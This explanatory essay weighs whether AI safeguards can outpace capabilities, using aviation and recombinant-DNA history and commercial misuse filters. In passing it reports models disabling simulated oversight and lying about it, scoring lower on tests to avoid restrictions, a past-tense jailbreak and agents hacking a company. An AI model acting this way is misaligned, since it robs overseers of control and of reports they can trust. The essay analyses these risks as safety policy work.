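# Can AI safeguards stay ahead of AI capabilities?

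## The two arguments, and what it means to be ahead

AI safeguards are measures that keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some are built into the product, such as a filter that blocks requests for weapon-making instructions. Others are outside it, such as limits on who may use a model, sealed test environments, repairs to software that attackers might target, and laws. Each safeguard guards against a capability, which is something an AI system can do when a person or the system itself tries to get it done. Harm can come from misuse, when people use the system to do damage, or from loss of control, when the system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it.

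Doubts about whether people could control intelligent machines are nearly as old as computers. In the 1950s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine able to learn would not necessarily make the decisions people would have made. The dispute has intensified now that companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and turn them into agents, which act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. One camp expects society to make AI safe as the technology develops, as it did with aircraft and factory machines. The other thinks AI's abilities can advance faster than human understanding, so that safeguards arrive too late or fail the first time anyone needs them.

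### The reassuring argument

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, gives the fullest statement of the optimistic case in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He answers Wiener by treating AI as one more technology, which engineers develop in increments, design to meet several conditions at once, test before use, and keep adjusting afterwards. His evidence is the safety record of the twentieth century. Around 1900, Western societies tolerated shocking numbers of deaths in factories, in homes, and on the roads and railways. Then people came to value human life more, governments and engineers used accident statistics to write rules and redesign machines, and death rates in all three settings fell by more than 95 per cent from their highs in the first half of the century.

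Pinker thinks that scenarios in which an AI causes disaster by pursuing a badly worded goal are self-refuting. They assume that people would be gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to "give it control of the universe without testing how it works", and that the machine would be clever enough to rewire brains but unable to understand what its users meant. He also doesn't see why a smart machine would want power. He attributes humans' desire to dominate rivals to evolution, and finds nothing in intelligence itself that requires it.

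Parts of the essay are out of date. Pinker wrote that AI worked only on problems that required no stepwise or abstract reasoning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several systems have solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard. The report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Pinker's main point still holds, because it concerns the habits of engineers rather than the limits of software.

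Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made the same point while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he imagined engineers in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet and putting a thousand people on board without testing it, hoping it wouldn't blow up. He said that would be stupid, and nobody did it. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering, most of which outsiders didn't understand, though they could imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail. LeCun expects AI to become safe in the same way, with designers hard-wiring objectives that a system cannot violate, much as legislators write laws for people. He conceded that engineers "haven't even begun to solve" this problem, since nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system, and that working at Meta colours his opinion to some extent.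 TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error that made flying safe killed thousands of passengers.

In 2026 the most prominent advocate is Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. He said on Joe Rogan's podcast that progress comes "a click ahead, not a galaxy ahead" (Ticong, 2025, *AI Is Becoming Safer, Not Scarier, Nvidia CEO Tells Joe Rogan*). He argued that all the major developers move at roughly the same pace, so no single system can get far ahead of the rest. He compared this with cybersecurity, where defenders watch attacks as they happen and share fixes, and said that powerful AI systems would similarly check one another and catch the outliers early.

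Since then he has become blunter. He told Axios in July 2026 that talk of the end of humanity was "complete nonsense" and that policymakers should not restrict AI over scenarios that have not materialised. Two months later, in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero and said existing law on product liability and unauthorised entry was sufficient. He does not dismiss safety. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*, says he compared AI to cars, which grew safer as they advanced, and quotes his rule of thumb: "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should".

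Huang has a large financial stake in this debate. Nvidia's chips power the models in question, demand for those chips has lifted the company's market value to $5.3 trillion, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are its customers. When CBS News asked why Americans should trust him on safety, he replied that Nvidia's success depends on its products being deployed safely and that its value would fall otherwise. Hong points out that Nvidia has incentives on both sides, since full speed sells chips but heavier security against rogue agents would too, and Nvidia launched a product for that purpose in late September 2026. Huang's stake is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't make them false.

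### The argument in premises

None of the three sets the case out step by step. Doing so takes six premises, some of which they state and some of which they need without stating:

1. AI capability grows in small steps, so a dangerous capability shows up first in small failures.
2. Society survives those failures and learns from them.
3. Between the warning and the serious danger there is enough time to build a protection.
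4. The builders can tell whether the protection works.
5. They will pay for it, even when a rival who skips it might get ahead.
6. The protection covers enough systems that one unprotected copy cannot undo it.

If all six hold, a working protection will be in place before AI can do harm from which society cannot recover.

That conclusion is more modest than the popular claim that society always builds the protection before the technology becomes dangerous, which Pinker's own figures contradict. A 95 per cent fall from a peak means that people kept dying in factories, cars and aircraft at close to the peak rate until regulations and redesigns caught up. Society could make these technologies safer because each accident was small enough for it to survive and learn from the statistics. Huang's argument depends on accidents being that small even more than Pinker's does, because he would have lawmakers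 wait until a harm is real before they restrict anything.

The opposing argument is that AI's capabilities can outrun its builders' understanding, in which case nobody learns whether a safeguard works until it is needed. By then, engineers may still be building it, or it may be in place and fail. With most hazards, the survivors would find the fault and fix it. But if an AI system could stop people from regaining control, there might be no second attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. People who hold this view can accept that safeguards usually arrive in time. They need only one sufficiently grave hazard for which one of the six premises is false. Even then, they must show that the safeguard's failure would lead to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki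 and Sienicki, 2026) insists that each step from a first failure to an irreversible outcome needs its own evidence.

### Lead and lag

Which side was ahead in a given case depends on when an AI system first had the capability and when a safeguard against it first worked. The capability counts from the day a system has it, even if nobody has yet done harm with it. The safeguard counts only from the day it works, which may be long after a company announced it or a parliament voted for it. The time between the two dates is the safeguard's lead if it came first, or its lag if the capability did. For example, a filter that starts working in March against something models could first do the previous September has a lag of six months.

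Sienicki and Sienicki call it a "control lag" when consequential changes to AI systems come faster than people can assess them and respond. Such a lag does not have to end in harm. They note that restrictions already in force may happen to cover the change, or the developer may delay the release until the response is ready. The lag becomes a problem when neither happens and the system goes into use.

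How much a lag matters depends on how much the capability grows in the meantime. If a capability doubles every *d* months and the safeguard takes *T* months to build, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) during that time. If the capability doubles every 4 months and the safeguard takes 12, the capability doubles three times and is 8 times as large when the safeguard is ready as when work began. With a doubling time of 7 months, the factor is 2^(12/7), or about 3.3.

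| Time to build the safeguard | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 10.8 times |

This growth is usually measured by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, so a model with a one-hour horizon at 50 per cent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Bengio and colleagues give seven months as the average doubling time since 2019. They also report that by the end of 2025 agents could reliably do some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, which is roughly the 3.3-fold growth in the table. The four-month doubling time is an assumption,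 included to show how much depends on the pace. At that rate, a developer who starts work on a safeguard when agents can do an hour's work would finish it when they can do a full working day's.

Suppose a safeguard takes twelve months to build and a capability doubles every four months. To have the safeguard ready on the day the capability reaches a dangerous level, the builder must start when the capability is at an eighth of that level, while the danger is still a forecast. A rule against acting on scenarios that have not materialised therefore guarantees that any really new protection will lag the danger by at least the time it takes to build. The only open question is whether measures already in force can provide enough protection until then.

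None of this measures danger. An eightfold rise in time horizon may cross no important threshold, or several. If agents go from one hour to eight, many can now do a harmful job that takes a skilled person six hours, but they still mostly cannot do one that takes forty. Danger also depends on what an agent has access to. An agent with permission only to read a database cannot alter it, however capable its model is. Defenders can also benefit from a gain in capability, which they may use to find and repair weak points. Time-horizon tests have limits too, so even the capability figure is an estimate.

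Safeguards can grow as fast as AI capabilities and still be inadequate. Suppose that, on a common scale, AI systems pose 100 units of demand and safeguards can handle 40. If both double, the figures become 200 and 80, and the shortfall grows from 60 units to 120. If both grow by the same amount instead, the shortfall stays at 60, which was already too much. Conversely, safeguards that start with a wide margin can still suffice after that margin has shrunk for years. Sienicki and Sienicki make both points about what they call the capability-control gap, and they warn that no agreed scale exists for either side of it. The comparison therefore has to be made hazard by hazard, with dates, rather than with one overall score.

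### Six questions

Each premise turns into a question that one can put to an actual case.

*Do small failures give warning?* If AI advances in small steps, mild failures should come before severe ones, and some of the evidence fits. A review by Bengio and colleagues describes laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. These attempts were mostly crude, and the models either failed in basic ways or got caught, which is about as good a warning as we could expect. But the same review finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that in some experiments they scored lower on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. If a fault appears only outside testing, we get no warning before it does damage.

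If a safeguard does fail, *can society survive the failure and learn from it?* The kind of learning Pinker describes needs records, and AI has few. Bengio and colleagues write that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to assess how well current practices reduce risk. On survival, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that humans are scattered, live in very different circumstances and adapt, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. That is a fair demand, and predictions of extinction from most AI hazards plainly do not meet it. Severe loss of control is the difficult case, because by definition regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

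The doubling-time calculations bear on a third question, whether there is enough time, but the answer depends on the safeguard. Developers can revise some technical restrictions quickly, but legislation typically takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

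*Can the builders tell whether the safeguard works?* The jet analogy seems weakest here. Aircraft makers could test a jet because the test resembled the flight. AI has what Bengio and colleagues call an evaluation gap, meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards. In one case, researchers got round a model's safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Mature safety-critical industries commonly have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet offer comparable assurances for AI. Pinker is right that nobody sensible hands control to an untested machine, but an AI system can pass its tests and still behave differently after release.

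Another question is whether developers will pay for safeguards when they face competition. A company that delays a release for further testing can lose customers to a less cautious one, and governments face a similar choice when they suspect that other countries will not slow down. Huang replies that unsafe products would cost Nvidia its value. That incentive is real, but Bengio and colleagues explain that it shrinks when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Many of the harms from AI also fall on people who never bought anything from the developer.

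*Does one unprotected copy undo the rest?* The question matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, so that anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it. LeCun, whose employer was giving its models away at the time, told TIME that such models had been around for several years without the mass disinformation, cyberattacks or engineered pathogens that critics predicted. That record is only partial evidence about stronger models. Huang hopes that other AI systems would catch an unprotected one. Two findings in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are reasons not to rely on this too heavily: a small number of models underpin many applications, and models that different developers built separately may still share weaknesses, so the monitoring system may have the same flaw as the system it monitors. Huang's view that every developer is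 close behind the leader also weakens his argument, because a capability that one company has safeguarded would soon appear at another, perhaps without the safeguards.

### The verdict of the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to a shared assessment of the current situation, as more than 100 experts guided it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues judge current risk management techniques to be "improving but insufficient". Attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they did, and developers can layer several imperfect protections so that one catches what another misses. But the attacks' success rate remains relatively high, no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable, and Bengio and colleagues do not know whether today's methods will work for more capable systems.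 Readers on either side can find support in this assessment, because it describes safeguards as improving but still inadequate without comparing how fast safeguards and capabilities are advancing.

The contributors agree that capabilities have improved faster than many experts anticipated. They differ on how quickly that will continue, how severe the risks may become, and how adequate existing safeguards will prove. They disagree most about loss of control. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others consider them implausible, either because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to identify dangerous behaviour and stop it. If the first argument is right, safeguards will never have to contain those capabilities. The second assumes that developers can tell whether their safeguards work. The report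 covers evidence up to December 2025 and concludes that AI systems still lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control at that time. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

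## Jet airliners and recombinant DNA

The reassuring argument relies on the history of other technologies, and LeCun chose the airliner as his example. It is a good test case because investigators and manufacturers have recorded jet crashes since the 1950s, so we can date both the danger and the protection. Airliners became safe after many people had died in them. With recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, biologists acted before anyone had fallen ill. In 1974 they postponed the experiments that worried them, and they resumed once they had agreed on precautions.

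### The de Havilland Comet

The British manufacturer de Havilland began designing the Comet, the first jet airliner, in 1946. To be profitable, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so air had to be pumped into the cabin for passengers to breathe. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of the court that investigated the Comet's later crashes, says the difference between cabin and outside pressure was about 50 per cent greater than usual. Every flight stretched the cabin on the way up and relaxed it on the way down. Repeated often enough, this can cause fatigue, in which metal cracks under a load that it would easily bear once.

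De Havilland knew it was going beyond anyone's experience, and it tested the Comet's cabin to double its working pressure. British and international rules required a cabin to withstand only a third more than its working pressure without lasting deformation. The company, the board that set British airworthiness requirements and other experts believed that a cabin that survived double pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. The Comet received its full certificate of airworthiness early in 1952, and the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) began carrying passengers in it on 2 May.

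Exactly a year later, a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm minutes after leaving Calcutta, and all 43 people on board died. An Indian inquiry blamed the storm or the pilot's handling of the aircraft in it, and that is still the official cause, according to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history by the US Federal Aviation Administration. On 10 January 1954 a second Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35. BOAC stopped its Comet flights while de Havilland modified the aircraft to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested", including engine fires, failing turbine blades and fatigue in the wings. Nobody suspected fatigue in the fuselage. Much of the Elba wreckage was still on the seabed when flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and this time the government withdrew the certificate.

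By then the Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours in total, with roughly one break-up per 8,000 hours.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, a government research centre, found the cause by putting the fuselage of another Comet in a tank of water. Investigators repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin until it reached flight pressure, then let the pressure fall. They used water because it compresses far less than air, so a rupture would not blow the fuselage to pieces. This Comet had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After another 1,830 cycles in the tank, it split at the corner of an escape-hatch window, where the squarish shape had concentrated the stress. The investigators then used a scale model to work out where the pieces of a cabin that failed this way would have fallen. Searchers went to the new area off Elba and within hours recovered a section of roof with two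 squarish openings for radio equipment. The section showed clear marks of fatigue, and the break-up had started there.

De Havilland did not run a fatigue test until the summer of 1953, when Comets had been flying for a year and regulators were starting to ask for one. The fuselage lasted 16,000 cycles, well beyond the 10,000 that the company planned for. But de Havilland had earlier pressurised the same prototype to double the working level, which made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue. The Comets in service had never been pressurised that far. The one lost off Elba had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the one lost off Naples 900, so the test had overstated the life of the fuselage by a factor of twelve or more.

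This complicates LeCun's comparison. He is right that nobody loads passengers into an untested jet, and de Havilland's engineers did test the Comet extensively. But their test specimen differed from the aircraft people boarded in a way they did not understand, and the good result made them more confident in a fuselage that was about to fail. There was no smaller failure to warn them before the first one killed everyone on board, and the inquiry attributed that crash to the weather.

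### From wreckage to rule

What came after Naples is the learning process that Pinker has in mind, and it has several distinct steps.

Someone has to recover the evidence. The Royal Navy had raised about 70 per cent of the Elba aircraft by the end of August 1954, using underwater television cameras. The sea off Naples was about 3,300 feet deep and the searchers recovered very little, so the court could say only that the cause was possibly the same as at Elba.

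People who did not build or operate the aircraft then have to work out what happened. Farnborough did the technical work. Lord Cohen, a judge appointed in September 1954, heard evidence in public with three expert assessors and reported on 1 February 1955. De Havilland and BOAC took part, and Cohen wrote that every party had shown a genuine wish to find the true cause.

Next, an authority has to compel the repair. According to Hansard (1955), the record of British parliamentary debates, the transport minister told the House of Commons on 16 February that the government accepted all of the court's recommendations. Asked whether new pressurised aircraft would have to pass tank tests like Farnborough's, he replied that, generally speaking, they would. The first Comets could not return to airline use without extensive and costly changes. The minister had power over them because an airliner cannot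 carry passengers without a certificate of airworthiness. Regulators today also issue airworthiness directives, which order operators to correct a fault in aircraft already flying. The FAA could find no such order for the Comet, but withdrawing the certificate kept the whole fleet on the ground.

Finally, the lesson has to be applied to aircraft that have not crashed, including those of other manufacturers. From July 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests. Reusing a strength-tested cabin had misled de Havilland. Later Comets had oval windows. Boeing and other manufacturers designed their jets so that if one part cracked, others would carry its load, whereas de Havilland had relied on each critical part lasting for a calculated lifetime. Modern standards combine the two approaches. This step is possible because aircraft of one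 type are nearly identical, so engineers who find a crack at the window corner of one know where to look on the others.

The rule came four years and two months after the first passenger flight in May 1952. Passengers were exposed to the danger for less than half of that time, because the Comets were grounded for the rest. The delay then hurt de Havilland's business. The Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*, a catalogue entry for a piece of the Elba wreckage, says that finding and curing the fault took four years, and that the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 came to dominate the market. De Havilland had been racing to be the first company to offer pressurised jet travel. It stopped selling an unsafe aircraft because the state withdrew permission to fly it, and its rivals learned from its accidents without bearing the losses.

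The industry also had to learn the lesson more than once. The FAA lists three later accidents that involved metal fatigue. A Boeing 707 lost part of its tail in 1977, a 737 lost 18 feet of its upper fuselage in 1988, and a 747 shed two engines in 1992. Every step after the first depends on investigators finishing their work. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* mentions a complaint from IATA, the airlines' trade association, that late investigations are holding up safety improvements.

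### Accident rates since 1959

Boeing's accident figures begin in 1959, usually taken as the start of the jet age. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* puts the rate that year at more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures, and the rate in 1969 at fewer than five. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights for 2025. That figure excludes the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified its cause. Including it gives four fatal accidents in 35.2 million flights, or 0.11 per million.

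On either count the rate has fallen by more than 99 per cent since 1959. There were so few jet flights that year that one crash more or less would have changed the rate a lot, but the rate has also fallen by close to 98 per cent since 1969. At the 1959 rate, airlines would have had more than 1,200 fatal accidents in 2025, or over three a day.

Other counts give somewhat different results because they cover different aircraft. IATA (2026) includes turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines) and reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025, or 0.18 per million. Because fatal accidents are so few, a year can improve on one measure and worsen on another. In 2025 the overall accident rate fell, but IATA recorded eight fatal accidents, up from seven in 2024, and AVweb counts 394 deaths, most of them from two crashes.

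Airbus also sorts jets into four generations by their technology. The rates below are ten-year averages. Those for the two newer generations are the latest available, and those for the two older ones are the last that Airbus calculated.

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Early automatic flight systems | 2.45 |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
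| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Electronic controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

Some of these gains coincided with the arrival of particular devices. Accidents in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87 per cent rarer in the third generation than in the second, after navigation displays and terrain warnings came in. Accidents in which the crew lost control in flight fell by 91 per cent between the third and fourth, when computers began to stop pilots from exceeding the aircraft's limits. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of design, because the newer aircraft also fly with better-trained crews and under stricter regulation. Airbus has a commercial reason to stress design, as its aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025, though it also credits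 regulation, training and safety culture.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 645 fatal accidents between 1959 and 2025, which killed 30,434 people on board and 1,282 on the ground or in other aircraft. Only 1,115 of the deaths on board came in the last ten years, although airlines now fly far more. The count starts too late to include the Comet break-ups of 1953 and 1954, and it omits aircraft built in the Soviet Union, its successor states and China.

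Pinker gives a fall of more than 95 and often 99 per cent for accidents in general, and jet travel fits the upper end of that range. The editors of TIME were also right that thousands of passengers died along the way. If anything, they understated the number, though many of those deaths had causes that engineers already understood, so nobody learned anything new from them. The two statements are compatible because engineers achieved Pinker's reduction partly by studying the accidents that TIME's editors had in mind.

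So aviation supports the claim that societies learn to make dangerous machines very safe, but not that they do so before accidents happen. Even after the worst crash, other people could recover the wreckage, ground the fleet and change the rules. That would be impossible after a failure that left nobody to learn from it.

### A pause before anyone was hurt

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, described her laboratory's plans on a course at Cold Spring Harbor, a research centre in New York State. Paul Berg, who ran the laboratory, wanted to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to other DNA and put the result into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher teaching the course, telephoned Berg in alarm. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and bacteria that escaped from the laboratory might carry tumour genes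 into people. Berg couldn't show that this was impossible. His group later joined the DNA in a test tube, but he gave up the plan to put it into bacteria.

In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford, Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, and their colleagues showed a simple way to make bacteria copy foreign genes. Many other laboratories could now expect to do the same, so one careful scientist would not have been enough for long. Biologists who heard about the work at a conference that summer asked its two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to write to the US National Academy of Sciences. The Academy then asked Berg to form a committee.

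The committee answered with an open letter in *Science* in July 1974. Its eleven signatories, who included Berg, Cohen and Boyer, asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, where strains with those traits did not already exist. The other would join DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were judging a potential risk and had little experimental evidence. Their request had no legal force, but Berg later maintained that researchers everywhere had observed it.

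In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists but also lawyers and physicians, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast to decide how work could restart. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The physical precautions ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with filtered air. As a biological precaution, researchers would use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, so any that escaped through a broken seal or a technician's carelessness would probably die. For the most dangerous experiments, such as copying genes from highly infectious organisms, the participants kept the ban in place.

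The general pause had lasted seven months. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines, with four levels of physical containment and a list of forbidden experiments. Anyone the NIH funded had to follow the guidelines.

This protection did not come entirely first, since researchers could copy foreign genes in bacteria in 1973, a year before the letter and three years before the guidelines. But people who could have done the experiments that caused the most concern chose to wait, and no one is known to have fallen ill in the meantime. That is much closer to the popular idea of safety coming before danger than anything in the Comet's history.

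### Why the pause held

Few laboratories had the enzymes and the skill to do this work in 1974, and the people who ran them mostly knew one another. Several of the leading laboratory heads had signed the letter. A researcher who ignored it would have had trouble publishing the results and would have faced colleagues who had given up the same experiments.

Public funders could also act without waiting for a new law. NIH paid for much of American biomedical research and could withdraw a grant from anyone who broke its rules. In Britain, the government-funded Medical Research Council told its own laboratories to observe the pause.

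Very little profit was at stake at first. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, so commercial interest already existed, but Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first company built on the technique, until April 1976. A laboratory that waited seven months had no customers or investors to lose, though it might lose priority for a discovery.

Compliance became harder once the stakes rose. Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were competing with a Harvard group to copy the gene for insulin, which had obvious medical and commercial value. They used a carrier for the gene that NIH had not yet certified. When they realised this, they destroyed the material and later repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the episode became public and led to questions in the US Senate. Nobody was harmed, but this single breach happened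 under written rules, at a leading university, within three years of a voluntary request that scientists everywhere had apparently followed.

The request was also modest. It covered only a few named experiments and came with a promise of a meeting early the next year. Scientists could pause those experiments for a short time without having to decide how dangerous the whole field was.

### The fears that shrank and the one nobody discussed

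The hazards turned out to be much smaller than the letter's signatories had feared. The *E. coli* strain that laboratories used had lived in culture for decades and was poor at colonising the human gut. At the end of the 1970s, NIH scientists ran a test similar to the experiment Berg had abandoned. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only light precautions or were exempt.

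Critics therefore saw the whole exercise as a costly false alarm. James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, came to regret signing the 1974 letter. In the critics' view, researchers had spent money and time on unnecessary containment and had frightened the public by advertising their worries. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months in 1976 and 1977.

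Some of that is hindsight. Nobody had the evidence in 1974, and biologists gathered much of it while the precautions were in force. NIH could also loosen its guidelines as results came in, which limited the burden they imposed. Congress considered turning the controls into law in 1977, which would have made them slower to undo, but passed nothing. Making early measures easy to withdraw is one partial answer to the evidence dilemma, because a mistaken measure then does less harm.

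Because the hazard was small, sealed rooms and weakened bacteria never had to stop an epidemic, and we don't know whether they would have. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that experts can hold back before anyone is hurt, but only weak evidence that the protection they build in the meantime will work against a serious threat.

The other main criticism is that the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. They confined the meeting to accidents because they thought laboratory safety was hard enough to settle in four days. At the time, the Soviet Union was expanding a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. The arrangement depended on everyone involved wanting to avoid the harm. NIH could cut off a careless professor's grant, but it had no power over a government that concealed its work.

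Those conditions hold only partly for advanced AI. A small number of companies build the most capable models, much as a small number of laboratories could splice genes in 1974. But private investors finance most of the work, and the developers compete for paying customers. These companies also cannot plan only for accidents, as the organisers of Asilomar did, because they sell their models to the public and some buyers will want to do harm.

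## Filters against misuse on commercial models

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), meant mainly to stop people using the model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Two months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on the web, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology, the level at which the company had promised stronger safeguards. Neither company had shown that its model could help someone build a weapon, but both acted as a precaution because they couldn't rule it out.

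Paul Berg was in much the same position in 1971 and gave up his experiment, but Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models with filters. Those filters have to withstand customers who try to bypass them. They give society a lead only if they work and were in place before the dangerous capability appeared.

### The layers of protection

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July 2026, describes several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trains the models to refuse requests for help with weapons or serious cyberattacks. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen users' messages and the models' answers. A quick classifier flags messages that touch on dangerous areas of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower one, which assesses how dangerous the answer is and can block it. For its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI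 added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity looks like the start of a harmful answer, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until a second check clears it.

Other safeguards apply to the customer. If an account keeps asking for dangerous help, OpenAI may review it, first with software and sometimes with a human reviewer, and can restrict or ban it. Security researchers and biologists often have good reasons to ask the same questions an attacker would, so they can apply for vetted access to a more permissive version, which OpenAI still monitors.

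Two imperfect layers of protection can be much better than one. If refusal training and a classifier each missed one dangerous request in 20, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in 400 would get past both. OpenAI trains the layers separately for this reason. But attackers look for requests that both layers miss, so the real protection is weaker than this calculation suggests. On a deliberately difficult set of test cases, OpenAI's classifiers caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous biology material and 80.6 per cent of the dangerous cybersecurity material.

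OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than about single dangerous answers. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal one works repeatedly on a whole class of requests that the model should refuse. Serious harm usually takes many steps. OpenAI estimates that a major cyberattack needs dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that someone growing a pathogen would need help with one problem after another. An attacker who had to find a new jailbreak for each exchange would make slow progress and risk a ban.

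### Was the danger there in 2025?

The best evidence on the biology precaution comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment that began about a month after Claude Opus 4 came out. 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with hardly any laboratory experience, spent up to eight weeks in a real laboratory. Their tasks modelled the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. 76 people were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4. All the models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial came close to testing what would have happened without the precaution.

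The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). Specialists had expected 27 per cent and experienced forecasters 12 per cent.

AI did help with parts of the work. In the group that had it, 68.8 per cent of participants grew cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, and those who succeeded did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups found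 YouTube more helpful than any single model.

None of this rules out a real danger. Few people in either group completed the core tasks, so even if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and they used those available in mid-2025. But the organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

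The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has less reassuring results. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible laboratory instructions for producing a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues found no link between the amount of use and success. The results on instructions and on laboratory work can both be right, since writing a good procedure is easier than carrying one out with unfamiliar equipment.

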